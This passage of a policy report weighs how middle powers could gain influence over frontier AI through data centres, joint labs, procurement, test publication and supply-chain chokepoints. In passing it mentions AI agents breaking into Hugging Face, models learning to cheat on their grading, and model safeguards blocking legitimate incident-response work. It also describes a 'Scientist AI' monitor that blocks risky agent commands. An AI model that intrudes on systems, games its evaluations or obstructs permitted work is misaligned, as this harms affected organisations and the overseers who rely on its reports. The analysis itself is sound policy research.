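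Delay turned out to matter most. A one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks costs $338 million. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 percent of the initial investment and cost roughly the same everywhere, so cheap land or labour saves little. A delay postpones nearly $200 million of revenue for each month the site could have run at full capacity.

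They estimate that a typical project takes 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the UK, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Connecting to the grid is the usual cause of delay. Companies can get power sooner by putting gas turbines or other generators on site, but this costs more and works badly for the largest data centres.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues therefore want governments to speed up permits and grid connections instead of subsidising electricity or cutting taxes. One cheap reform is to charge for a place in the connection queue. People in the industry told them that two-thirds of data centres' power requests disappear when developers have to pay. In Britain, where 315 data centres were waiting for a connection in June 2026, a fee could quickly show which projects are real.

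The estimates are less certain than the precise figures suggest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate-to-low confidence in their timelines outside the United States, and they assume that a site earns the same revenue in every country. But they found that renting comparable chips costs 23 percent more in South Korea than in most of the other countries, which would make it a better location than their ranking implies. A 5 percent rise in revenue adds 8.5 percent to a site's value, so customers willing to pay more could make up for some delay.

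The results also describe what a company loses by waiting, which differs from what the host country loses. A safety institute that gets its 800 chips a year late loses some research time, though it may be able to rent chips elsewhere in the meantime.

### Who controls a data centre?

The Loughton plan shows how many parties can have a say over one building. The site is in Britain, Nscale would have owned the data centre, Microsoft would have rented its capacity, and Nvidia would have supplied the chips. The US government also has authority over Microsoft and Nvidia because they are American companies.

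The host state has the most leverage before construction, when the company needs planning permission and a grid connection. After the site opens, the state can tax it, inspect it, enforce rules about where data stays, and require security measures. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that it is easier to regulate and negotiate with a company that has invested in a country than with one that serves it from abroad. But they accept that a host does not automatically control the models that run on its soil, and that a local copy of a model soon becomes outdated without the developer's updates.

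The operator decides who gets time on the machines, and its staff hold the passwords. A customer such as Microsoft controls its own software and data, including any model weights it stores there. Nvidia cannot give orders to either, but both depend on it for software updates and new chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a data centre replaces its chips every four years, so a supplier's refusal to sell would gradually make the site obsolete.

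The US government can cause such a refusal by denying export licences. American export rules can also still apply to American-designed chips after they leave the United States, so a foreign owner may need permission to resell them to another country. A different kind of order can stop an American company from offering its model to foreigners, as happened in June 2026, even if the model runs on chips in their own country.

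A host government could go further and take over the building. Many countries can legally requisition private property in an emergency, but they would normally owe the owner compensation, and a foreign company could bring a claim under an investment treaty. The police could enter the site, and the grid operator could cut its power within minutes.

Seizure would give the government useful hardware, but probably not a frontier model. A careful operator encrypts stored weights and keeps the keys elsewhere. The only readable copy is then in the chips' working memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. The government could use the seized chips to run open-weight models if it had engineers who could operate them. But the seizure would make it hard to buy more chips or persuade any other company to invest.

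Threatening to shut a site down has similar problems. Microsoft had planned to use Loughton for its UK cloud services, so British customers might have been the first to suffer. The 23,040 chips would have equalled about 58,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that the world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026, so losing Loughton would have removed about 0.3 percent of global capacity.

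### Would a coalition give hosts more influence?

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that democracies could have much more influence if they built data centres together. They propose a loose coalition led by the United States. They argue that the US cannot build enough on its own because it is short of grid capacity and faces growing local opposition to data centres. Gulf states can build quickly, but they have close ties to China and are exposed to war. In March 2026 Iran struck two of Amazon's data centres in the UAE. Allies could offer sites, power, capital and parts of the supply chain in return for tax revenue and more say over how companies develop AI.

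To address safety directly, the coalition's members could do joint safety research, agree on common rules for incident reporting and outside testing, and recognise each other's safety tests. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also compare a country or bloc with a meaningful share of the world's compute to a member of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They think even a single-digit percentage would be enough to impose real costs, if the host could credibly take it offline.

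Leicht uses the same comparison in *Datacenter Delusions*, a 2025 essay, and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. A major oil power in the 2010s controlled around 5 percent of world production. Leicht thought the UAE might reach 5 to 10 percent of world compute if everything went well, but that the EU's gigafactories and France's projects together would provide perhaps 2 percent. Leicht expected this capacity in early 2027, but the gigafactories are now due in 2028.

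Five percent of the March 2026 total would be about a million H100-equivalents, or 400,000 chips like those in Abilene. At about €50,000 per chip, based on the gigafactory budget, they would cost roughly €20 billion. A large bloc could afford that, but the world total is growing fast, so the same chips would be a smaller share by the time they were running. If American companies owned the chips, the bloc would also have to override them before it could withhold any computing power.

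The coalition depends on the US government treating its allies as partners. In the Carnegie paper, published on 8 June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues called allies' worries about American reliability understandable but argued that American technology was still indispensable. Four days later, the US banned foreign access to Anthropic's best models. Both of the paper's points seem right, so hosts have reason to get American commitments in writing before they approve the data centres. The commitments could cover safety as well as access.

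The delay figures suggest that a host government can use faster approval as a bargaining chip. If approval a year earlier is worth about $550 million to the owner of a 100-megawatt site, a government that can deliver it could ask for a lot in return. A country where projects take 40 months has less to offer until it fixes its grid.

### Which uses survive Leicht's criticism?

Leicht mainly criticises governments for buying compute without deciding what it is for. The four possible goals the essay describes are running a few sensitive AI services domestically, running all of a country's AI services domestically, training specialised models, and training frontier models. Each needs different chips, buildings and security. Most of the national projects Leicht looked at aimed for 100,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents within two years, with little special security, few plans for ambitious training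 and no estimate of domestic demand. Leicht calls this scale "No Man's Land" because it is more than a country needs for its sensitive services and too little to compete at the frontier or influence the world market.

Leicht worried that these data centres would struggle to find buyers, since prices for renting older chips had been low and volatile. This part of the argument has held up poorly. By May 2026, the lowest on-demand price that Phillips-Robins and colleagues found for a GB200 was $10.50 an hour, and a Wall Street analyst told them that anyone with power for the chips would find customers. But Loughton and Stargate UK show that strong demand worldwide does not guarantee customers for a particular site.

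The criticism does not apply to evaluations and safety research, which have a clear purpose and need few chips. Any country here could afford them, and a government that already has a machine like Isambard-AI can reserve part of it for this work.

Domestic computing power is also useful for sensitive public services, if the government first works out which services those are. Leicht gives good reasons to run some AI domestically, such as protecting secret data and keeping systems running when they cannot tolerate an interruption, and the June ban made the second reason more pressing. The government would also need a model that nobody abroad can withdraw, which for now usually means an open-weight one. Together with testing and research, these services might need about 20,000 H100-equivalents, slightly less than Jupiter has. At the gigafactories' price per chip, that would cost around €400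 million.

The case for running all of a country's AI at home is much weaker. Leicht points out that this would probably cost far more than buying the service abroad, and that the country would still have to import new chips and models. It makes more sense to protect the most important services and buy the rest from several suppliers.

Hosting foreign data centres can be worthwhile when private investors pay for them and local people do not pay for them through higher electricity bills. The host country gets tax revenue and a company with assets there that it could lose, but no right to inspect the company's models. A government that wants that right has to negotiate it before construction starts.

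The gigafactories only partly address Leicht's objection. The public sector will buy time on them, so they will have at least one customer. But EuroHPC JU says they will offer frontier training, further training and everyday use of models to researchers, companies and public bodies, so it is unclear which need determined their size. They would be most useful for training specialised models on confidential data, such as data from European hospitals or factories, if enough organisations want this.

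Frontier training is the only use on the list that needs hundreds of thousands of chips working together under one organisation. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the leading cluster $20.6 billion. Leicht doubts that middle powers are serious about this goal, because they have no plan for hiring the researchers and cannot explain why they would succeed where most well-funded companies have failed. A government that wants a gigafactory for frontier training would need a frontier lab to use it.

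## Could these countries build a frontier lab of their own?

Several middle powers already have companies that train large general-purpose models. The best known is Mistral AI in Paris, which three researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded in April 2023. In 2026 it raised €3 billion in one round at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung Electronics led the round and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg took part, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

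Mistral's latest model, Large 4, came out in October 2026. It has a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time. Training took about two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, reports Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Those chips equal roughly 10,000 H100s, so at 40 percent of peak speed the total would be:

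10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations a second × 0.4 × 60 days × 86,400 seconds a day ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but only about 4 percent of the estimate for xAI's Grok 4, which came out fifteen months earlier.

Large 4 does best on coding. Mistral says the model solved 41 percent of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. That matches China's GLM-5.3 but is well below the 60.9 percent scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

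Broader tests show a wider gap. Artificial Analysis (2026), a benchmarking firm, combines nine evaluations into one index. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, the best Chinese model had 46, and the best models with downloadable weights, both Chinese, had 32. A preview of Mistral Large 4 scored 25, according to Le Fil IA's *Mistral Large 4 passe de 38 à 25 points* (2026), an AI-written news summary. Mistral trained the model further before releasing the weights, so the final version may score higher.

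The preview had scored 38 on an earlier version of the index, making it the best model from outside the United States and China, according to *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026). Artificial Analysis then switched most of the index to tests with private questions or answers. Twelve open models lost 12 to 16 points while Opus 5.5 lost none, so the older tests had probably overstated the open models' abilities.

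Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha announced a partnership in April 2026, and Schwarz Group, a major shareholder in Aleph Alpha, committed $600 million in future financing. Goldman (2026) writes in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* that Cohere has struggled to keep pace with the American leaders. Japan has Sakana AI, a Tokyo company founded by former Google researchers. Britain has more frontier expertise than either, but much of it is at Google DeepMind, which Alphabet owns.

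### South Korea's two programmes

The South Korean government launched a contest in 2025 to build a national model. It gives the competitors chips and eliminates some teams at each stage. Three teams were left in August 2026, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage. The judges dropped a start-up, Motif Technologies, although its model ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index at the time (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points, and Motif did worse on usability.

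The contest's original goal was to reach about 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. Officials have since acknowledged that rapid progress abroad changed the competition, especially after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026. They now describe the contest as a way to get Korean models into industry and public services, and plan to start a separate frontier project in March 2027, according to Lee (2026) in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

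South Korea's government would invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in the frontier project in return for shares. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won of this would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won would buy training data. Participating companies would also have to raise private money. *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정* (서, 2026) reports that an opposition lawmaker put the total at 16 trillion won, including 11 trillion from private investors.

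The project is less ambitious than its name suggests. The government wants to compete with the leading Chinese open models, and the best of those with released weights were 26 points behind Opus 5.5 in October. The project's funding was also in some doubt. The money was to come from a new Future Response Fund, according to 이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026), but parliament cut that fund's planned spending by 6.4 trillion won when it passed the budget on 2 December, according to 박's *'사상 최대' 825조원 내년 예산안 국회 통과…정부안보다 4.1조 순증* (2026).

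The frontier project probably kept most of its money. In September the science ministry had asked for 9.4 trillion won for AI as a whole (서, 2026, *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*), and the total was still 9.4 trillion after the vote (김, 2026, *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요*).

### The Blueprint: pool what these countries already have

Abecassis and colleagues think no middle power can stay at the frontier alone, but that a group of them could get there. They argue first that training a model costs the same whether a million people use it or a billion, while the cost of running it grows with use. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the proposal on the OECD's AI website, compares training to writing a book and running the model to printing copies. Countries could share the cost of training and each pay for their own use of the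 model.

The partnership would begin with public supercomputers such as Jupiter and add the EU's gigafactories as they opened. Some training could run across data centres in several countries. France's supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol are developing methods for this that let each centre keep its data. But Abecassis and colleagues accept that chips in one place still perform better. They also expected the gigafactories by 2027, at least a year earlier than the EU now does.

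Members would also share the cost of the most expensive training data, which experts write or label by hand. Companies might license their data to the partnership on favourable terms. This could help most in fields such as manufacturing, where members have data that American developers lack.

On talent, Abecassis and colleagues point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The figure includes people who grew up in France or Canada and now work in California, so it measures ties to these countries and is weak evidence of how many researchers would move. Citation counts also reflect influential papers more than the engineering skill that large training runs require.

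The Blueprint proposes that the partnership concentrate on general abilities such as reasoning and on making models reliable, rather than try to match the number of chips American companies have. It would leave most products to companies in member countries. Abecassis and colleagues cite DeepSeek and Mistral as evidence that good design can make up for some missing compute. In the October scores, the best released models from DeepSeek and Mistral were 26 and 33 points behind the leader, which weakens that argument.

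### The Moonshot: $500 billion over four years

Leicht (2026) set out a much larger plan in *The Moonshot*, published just after the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026. Leicht reasons that if frontier AI determines which countries are strong, and the United States can't be trusted to share it, then middle powers need a frontier model of their own at almost any price. Leicht invites readers to treat the essay either as a plan or as a demonstration that the idea is absurd, and predicts at the end that governments will not attempt it.

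The lab would need about 3 million Blackwell-class chips, which would draw 5 to 6 gigawatts. Leicht bases the chip count on what one major American lab already has on order. The new lab would serve fewer customers than a major American lab, but it would need more chips for experiments because it would start from behind. By the conversion used for Mistral's chips, 3 million Blackwell-class chips are around 7.5 million H100-equivalents, or more than a third of the world's AI compute in March 2026.

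| Item in Leicht's budget | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Payments and subsidies to limit public opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Renting compute and taking over public supercomputers | $25 billion |
| Energy and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign AI agents | $3 billion |

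These items add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion. Leicht presents them as guesses at the right order of magnitude, and some are imprecise. For example, the budget includes $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, but at the stated pay of $5 million to $8 million a year they would cost less than $5 billion. The chip estimate could be too low, because it is based on a little under $100,000 for each chip and its share of a data centre. South Korea has budgeted almost three times as much per chip, though for a newer generation.

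The staff budget is so large because the lab would have to hire people away from American developers, and those people would give up shares that may soon be worth a great deal. A new public lab could not offer comparable shares, so it would pay cash. The recruits would bring knowledge of training methods that companies don't publish. Leicht compares this to a mostly legal form of industrial espionage and warns that it will stop working as labs restrict what each employee can see.

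AI agents would do much of the lab's work. American companies might refuse to sell their best agents to a competitor, and Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing rival ones. The lab would therefore use weaker agents until it could build its own. Leicht expects that, if all went well, the lab would have a first model a few months behind the frontier soon after the first clusters opened, and a frontier model about two years after launch.

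### Why do the two estimates differ so much?

The Blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, about 1 percent of Leicht's total. The two figures differ mostly because they cover different things.

| Estimate | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $6.6 billion: one leading training run in 2028 | Electricity and a share of the hardware's cost | Staff, experiments and failed runs |
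| $20.6 billion: one leading cluster in 2028 | Chips, servers and networking | Staff, power and the next cluster |
| $500 billion: four years of a frontier lab | Nearly everything a new lab would need, including political costs | Any income from selling the model |

Nobody should add the $6.6 billion to the $20.6 billion, because the price of the run already includes part of the price of the hardware. Abecassis and colleagues reached both numbers by extending past growth. They started with $480 million for Grok 4 in 2025 and multiplied it by 2.4 each year:

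$480 million × 2.4³ ≈ $6.6 billion

They started with a cluster price of $3 billion and multiplied it by 1.9 each year. If a lab bought a new leading cluster every year from 2026 to 2029 at these prices, it would spend about $76 billion. That is about a quarter of what Leicht sets aside for chips and data centres.

The remaining gap exists partly because the Blueprint's trend now looks too slow. At Leicht's prices, $20.6 billion buys about 215,000 Blackwell-class chips, equivalent to about 540,000 H100s. Meta's Prometheus site already had more than that in May 2026. Chips should become cheaper by 2028, but by then the largest site should be several times bigger. Abecassis and colleagues warned that their method was unreliable. They forecast that training runs would cost $1.15 billion in 2026, but also quoted a forecast of $5 billion to $10 billion by Anthropic's chief executive.

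American spending also supports the larger estimate. Leicht reports that in 2026 Anthropic was paying xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent a single cluster. This is $15 billion a year, more than twice the Blueprint's estimated cost of a leading run in 2028. Mistral's record funding round would cover the rent for about three months. Leicht's plan for a public lab would cost an average of $125 billion a year. That is around 40 percent of what all American companies were expected to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025, which Abecassis and colleagues put at over $300 billion.

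The Blueprint's smaller sums could pay for a good model, and perhaps one impressive training run, but they would not keep a lab at the frontier for several years. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that a continuing programme costs far more than one model.

### Members, votes and exits

Leicht would start with the EU, Canada and Australia. He would also invite the UK, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they would reliably join because they depend on the United States for security. Without them, the group would lack three of the five jurisdictions in this report, along with Britain's researchers and South Korea's memory-chip makers. Abecassis and colleagues name no members and suggest several levels of participation, from founders to research partners.

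Neither plan specifies how members would vote. At CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, each member state has one vote and pays roughly in proportion to its income. This arrangement would be harder to apply to an AI lab. If the EU joined as a single member, Canada and Australia could together outvote it while paying a small part of the bill, but if votes were proportional to contributions, the EU would decide everything. Leicht would at least keep the number of voters small by letting other countries buy access to the model without full voting rights.

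Both plans keep governments out of daily decisions. In Leicht's version, a small group of founders would run the lab like a private company, and each country would appoint a senior politician, or "czar", to deal with it. The czars' teams would explain the research to ministers and warn the founders when they were close to doing something governments would not accept. This should make the lab faster, but someone still has to decide whether a dangerous model can be released. Member countries would do well to reserve that decision for themselves and agree on the voting rule before the lab has such a model.

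Member countries will disagree about where to put the lab because the host gets the jobs and taxes. Leicht expects the lab to spread over several cities, while Abecassis and colleagues want a few core facilities so that enough good researchers work together. Each extra site also gives spies and thieves another target. The lab's weights and training secrets would be valuable to China and the United States, and a leak in one member country would expose all the others.

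Abecassis and colleagues let the founding members decide whether to license the model, run it centrally or publish the weights. Publishing would give every member permanent access, but nobody could withdraw the model if it turned out to be dangerous.

Members may also want to leave, especially if the US government offers them a better deal. Leicht imagines the US tempting the UK with data-centre investment and an exemption from export controls. To prevent this, members would commit most of their money, staff and facilities at the start and could not take them back. A government that left early would also lose its shares in the lab. These terms protect the money better than the data centres, since a departing member could still cut the power to any on its territory. The lab would therefore need enough capacity to survive the loss of any one site.

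The United States could also hurt the project by blocking sales of Nvidia's chips, even if it persuaded no one to leave. Leicht proposes that the coalition counter this by threatening to withhold its own supplies to the chip industry.

### A CERN for AI, or a safer kind of model?

People who call for a "CERN for AI" usually want a publicly funded international laboratory with shared facilities. Abecassis and colleagues draw on CERN, Airbus and ITER, the international fusion experiment. CERN is a good model for sharing costs but a weaker one for secrecy, because it publishes its results while frontier developers rely on trade secrets. CERN also has no commercial rivals racing to build bigger machines.

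Airbus is closer to what Leicht has in mind, because it had to compete with established American companies and sell a product. ITER is many years behind schedule, and an AI lab that ran even a few years late would finish a model that nobody needed. A CERN for AI makes more sense as a place for open research on safety and testing, where members would gain from publishing and could use a machine much smaller than a frontier cluster.

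A public lab could also try to build a different kind of AI. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the Blueprint and a pioneer of deep learning, launched a non-profit called LawZero in 2025 to do this. Most developers train agents that pursue goals in the world, but LawZero is working on what Bengio calls a "Scientist AI", which would try to explain and predict events without having goals of its own. If asked about a planned action, it would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm.

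A Scientist AI could supervise other companies' agents. Before an agent ran a command, the system would estimate the chance of serious damage and block the command if that chance exceeded a set limit. This would be directly relevant to vetting foreign models, and the system wouldn't need commercial skills such as selling software or writing adverts. But it would have to be nearly as capable as the agent to assess the agent's actions.

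Leicht considers LawZero unlikely to succeed. Nobody knows whether a new design will work or compete on the most important tasks, and if a better one exists, a developer with more chips and researchers will probably find it first. This is a strong objection to relying on LawZero for economic independence, but a weaker one when the goal is safety, because a company that discovered a safer design might not use it if customers preferred agents that acted on their own. Governments can fund research that companies have little reason to pay for, and a few hundred million dollars would support a lot of it.

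### Would a lab help with vetting and pressure?

People who have trained a large model know where the process tends to go wrong. They have seen a model learn to cheat on its grading, and they know which records would reveal it. An evaluator with that experience would ask a developer better questions and be harder to mislead. A national lab could also give its testers complete access to a strong model at every stage of training, which no foreign developer offers.

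AISI and METR became leading evaluators without a frontier lab, and a government can use open-weight models to teach much of the skill of evaluation. Building a frontier lab would also give its staff experience with problems that appear only at the largest scale, but that benefit is small relative to the lab's cost.

The case for a fallback is better. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to use Anthropic's models to respond. The models' safeguards blocked much of the work, and the staff switched to an open model from China's Z.ai, according to Nolan. Mistral's vice-president of science, Pierre Stock, says customers in regulated industries ask above all for assurance that nobody can cut them off. The European Commission could also threaten more convincingly to remove an American model from the market if hospitals and banks had an alternative.

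A country could keep many services running through a short loss of access without a frontier model. In 2026, access disappeared for less than three weeks, and a weaker model could have filled much of the gap. Leicht argues that a "fast follower", a lab that stays a few months behind, is useless in the cases that matter. If the United States locks away the best models, second place won't keep a country safe, and if it doesn't, the country can import them. The 2026 interruption fell between these two cases. Leicht accepts that followers are useful in such situations and would encourage them through ordinary economic policy.

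Abecassis and colleagues also expect a successful lab to make its members "rule-makers" in international negotiations. If governments discuss slowing AI development, a country with a frontier lab can offer to slow its own. Its lab can also show that a developer can accept outside inspectors and still make good models, which would make it harder for other companies to call inspections impractical. A country whose lab is far behind the leaders would have much less to offer, because other governments would gain little from that lab stopping.

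### Could a new lab make AI less safe?

A lab that caught up would add another competitor to a race that many people already consider too fast. American developers might cut their own tests short to stay ahead of it, and officials in Washington could use it as an argument against binding rules. It would also be one more organisation that could lose control of a model or have its weights stolen. A more successful lab would give its members more influence, but it would also increase these dangers and speed up the race more.

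Another problem with Leicht's plan is that it relies on the lab's own AI agents to speed up its research. AISI's directors warned the British prime minister about this practice in November 2026. A lab trying to catch up would be under particular pressure to give its agents more freedom and check them less.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that a public partnership would have no duty to make short-term profits and could choose safer methods. They also expect its reputation to attract researchers, which would push other labs to behave better to keep their own. The first point is reasonable but depends on the members staying patient. Leicht's lab would eventually have to win customers, and governments that had spent $500 billion would want results before the next election. A commitment to share safety research and stop at agreed danger thresholds would be more reassuring if it were in the founding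 treaty.

A lab could also take staff from the institutes that test foreign models. Leicht's budget comes to about $3.3 million a year for each of 3,000 technical staff, many times what AISI pays. Some of AISI's specialists would surely leave, and the czars would want others for their teams. Over a decade a lab might train more evaluators than it took, but the institutes would lose people in the years when they most needed them. Governments could reduce the damage by lending staff to the institutes at lab salaries, which would cost little compared with the rest of the project.

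Public ownership also gives a state a financial reason to go easy on its own lab. South Korea may soon have this problem. Its science ministry receives the risk reports that large developers must file under the AI Basic Act, and it also plans to put 4.7 trillion won into a frontier developer. Europe had a similar problem in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models that the AI Act now covers while Mistral and Aleph Alpha were lobbying against those rules. Foreign companies would quickly notice if a government inspected their models more strictly than its own. One remedy is to have another country's institute test the national lab's models and publish the results.

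Finally, the lab could arrive after the most important decisions have been made. If governments had agreed to Leicht's plan in June 2026, the first frontier model would have come in mid-2028. By December, they had not begun. Abecassis and colleagues argue that even if the attempt fell short, it would leave members with better researchers, data and infrastructure. They are probably right, but a country could get most of those things for far less money.

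Governments that already support national AI companies could start by asking for more access in return. Mistral planned to let developers, security specialists and government authorities test Large 4 for about three weeks before it published the weights. A government could make further public investment conditional on its institute having permanent access to models in training, to the records of failed runs and to the staff who worked on them. The institute's evaluators would learn from the inside how a large developer works, without the government having to build another one.

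## How could they turn expertise and infrastructure into pressure for safer AI?

Middle powers can influence a developer by threatening it with a loss or by offering it something it wants. A threat works only if refusing would hurt the developer more than complying and the developer believes the government would carry it out. Many threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would also hurt the government's own citizens and companies. Small demands are therefore easier to win than large ones. A company might accept an extra week of outside testing to keep one big customer, but no single customer could get it to stop training a model.

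The EU can already threaten to use its laws to keep a model off its market. The other forms of pressure differ in who can use them and how quickly they work.

| Means of pressure | Who holds it | Whom it hurts | Time to take effect | What it could credibly win | Likely retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing findings | Countries with a respected institute, above all the UK | One developer | Days | A fix for a particular flaw | Less access to the next model |
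| Public procurement | All five | Developers that want government customers | Months, as contracts come up | Test results and incident reports | Refusal to bid; trade complaints |
| Conditions on data centres | Countries with spare power and fast permits | Cloud companies, then developers | Months, if agreed before construction | Early access for the national institute | Building elsewhere |
| Limits on chip equipment, materials and memory | The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Chipmakers, then every developer | Weeks to years | American guarantees of access | Export controls, tariffs, weaker military support |
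| Diplomacy | The UK, as G20 president in 2027 | Nobody directly | A year or more | Common rules on testing and incidents | Refusal to sign or attend |

### Publishing what testers find

A government can publish test results without a new law, and a report that names a developer can reach that developer's customers the same day. Publication works best for flaws that the company can fix. Google's Project Zero security team normally gives other companies 90 days to fix a software flaw before it publishes the details. An AI institute could do the same with a shorter deadline, perhaps 30 days, because developers replace their models often.

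Publicity can also hurt the companies that cooperate most, because sharing more gives testers more to criticise, while a company that refuses access avoids the embarrassment. An institute could correct for this by publishing whether and when each company shared each new model, and with which safeguards switched off. This record would be of little use to attackers, and it would have shown immediately that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without sharing it first, which the public learned from the press five months later.

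Developers can respond to publicity by sharing less or by insisting on the right to edit what testers publish. Byrne, the MP who questioned Prime Minister Andy Burnham about AI in November 2026, told him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. A government that wants to use publicity has to settle its publication rights before the test begins.

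### Buying on conditions

A government can refuse to buy a model unless the developer hands over test results, reports incidents promptly and lets the national institute test each major update. These conditions apply only to companies that want the contract, so they raise fewer legal problems than a general law.

Public spending may be too small to move the largest developers, however. If 500,000 civil servants each used a million tokens a day for 250 working days, at $10 per million tokens, the government would spend:

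500,000 people × 250 days × $10 = $1.25 billion a year

Anthropic was reportedly paying that much every month in 2026 to rent a single cluster. The company also refused to drop its limits on military use when the Pentagon, a much more important customer, labelled it a supply-chain risk. A developer that cares enough about a policy can evidently accept losing a government contract. But a developer would find most safety conditions far easier to accept than giving up a policy it considers a matter of principle.

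Governments could increase their buying power by agreeing on shared purchasing conditions, or by asking banks and power companies to adopt them. The United States might complain that the conditions discriminate against its companies. All five jurisdictions and the United States belong to the World Trade Organization's agreement on government procurement, which limits such discrimination. A rule that also applied to Mistral or a Korean developer would therefore be easier to defend. A bigger practical risk is that the best developer declines to bid, leaving public services with a weaker model.

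### Safety conditions on data centres

A host government has the most to offer a company before construction, when it can speed up permits and grid connections. In return, it could ask for early access to any frontier model that will run at the site, computing time for its safety researchers, and strict protection of the model weights. The developer would have to sign the agreement itself, because a cloud company that owns the building can't promise access to someone else's model.

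Electricity may make these offers more valuable. Chatham House, a London think tank, considers it plausible that energy will be the main limit on AI development by 2030, even for the United States. It thinks energy could give middle powers more leverage than any other resource, and points to Canada, Sweden and Finland, where data centres need less power for cooling because the climate is cool. This helps the EU's Nordic members more than the UK, where new sites can wait years for a grid connection.

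A company that dislikes one country's conditions can build in another country that asks for less. Host countries could limit this by agreeing on minimum conditions, but each would be tempted to make an exception for a large investment.

### Chipmaking equipment, materials and memory

The most powerful threats involve chokepoints, the hard-to-replace stages of the AI supply chain that only a few firms or countries can perform. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, as Chatham House notes. These machines print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The shares below for Japan and South Korea are rough industry estimates from the mid-2020s.

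| Country | Product | Share of world supply | When a cut-off would reduce chip output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | 100 percent | After a year or more; sooner if ASML stopped repairs |
| Japan | Photoresist, a light-sensitive coating for chips | About 90 percent | Within months, because it does not keep for long |
| Japan | Machines that apply and develop the coating | About 90 percent | After a year or more |
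| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | About 80 percent | Within weeks or months, once stocks ran out |

Finished AI chips need no further supplies of these products, so a cut-off would leave every existing data centre running. Developers could finish their current models and release them. The cut-off would hurt them later, when they needed new chips, so threatening it is a poor way to stop a dangerous launch next month.

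The threat is also hard to direct at particular developers. Most of the chips come from factories in Taiwan that sell to companies such as Nvidia, and those companies supply careful and careless developers alike. ASML has never sold its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so withholding them would slow American developers and help Chinese ones catch up.

Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* found that ASML gave the Netherlands little leverage by itself in talks with the United States on export controls. Dylan interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials about the talks. The study treats ASML as the "most likely" case, because a monopoly on the most important chipmaking machine should give a country leverage if any company's position does. This is only a partial test, since it covers one negotiation, which was about limiting sales to China, and the Dutch were not threatening to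 cut off American supplies. But it should make other governments cautious about assuming that a large market share will win them concessions.

One reason for the weakness is that these countries also depend on the United States. ASML makes important parts of its light sources in California, and US export rules can reach chip equipment made abroad, as Brookings explains. Washington could therefore restrict ASML's supplies or its sales to other customers. It could also delay the Nvidia chips promised to South Korea, and it provides much of the military protection that Japan and South Korea rely on.

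Using a chokepoint can weaken it permanently. The Bennett School (2026), a public policy institute in Cambridge, describes how Japan restricted exports of chip chemicals to South Korea in 2019 and South Korea responded by developing its own supply. Replacing ASML's machines would take much longer than replacing a chemical, but the United States has more money and more reason to try than South Korea had. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* treats export controls on ASML's machines as a desperate measure.

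These countries could probably gain more by using their chokepoints in quiet negotiations than by imposing an open embargo. For example, they could offer reliable supplies for ten years if the US government guaranteed their institutes access to unreleased models. Threatening an embargo to stop AI development would be much less credible, because an embargo severe enough to work would also wreck their own industries.

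### Why a coalition can fall apart

Several countries acting together can threaten a greater loss than any one of them could alone, but the target can try to buy some of them off. Suppose five countries demand a safety measure that would cost the target $7 billion. Each country would cost the target $2 billion by withholding supplies, and would gain $1 billion from the measure.

| Countries that hold | Target's loss if it refuses | Cheaper choice for the target |
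|---|---|---|
| Five | $10 billion | Comply |
| Four | $8 billion | Comply |
| Three | $6 billion | Refuse |

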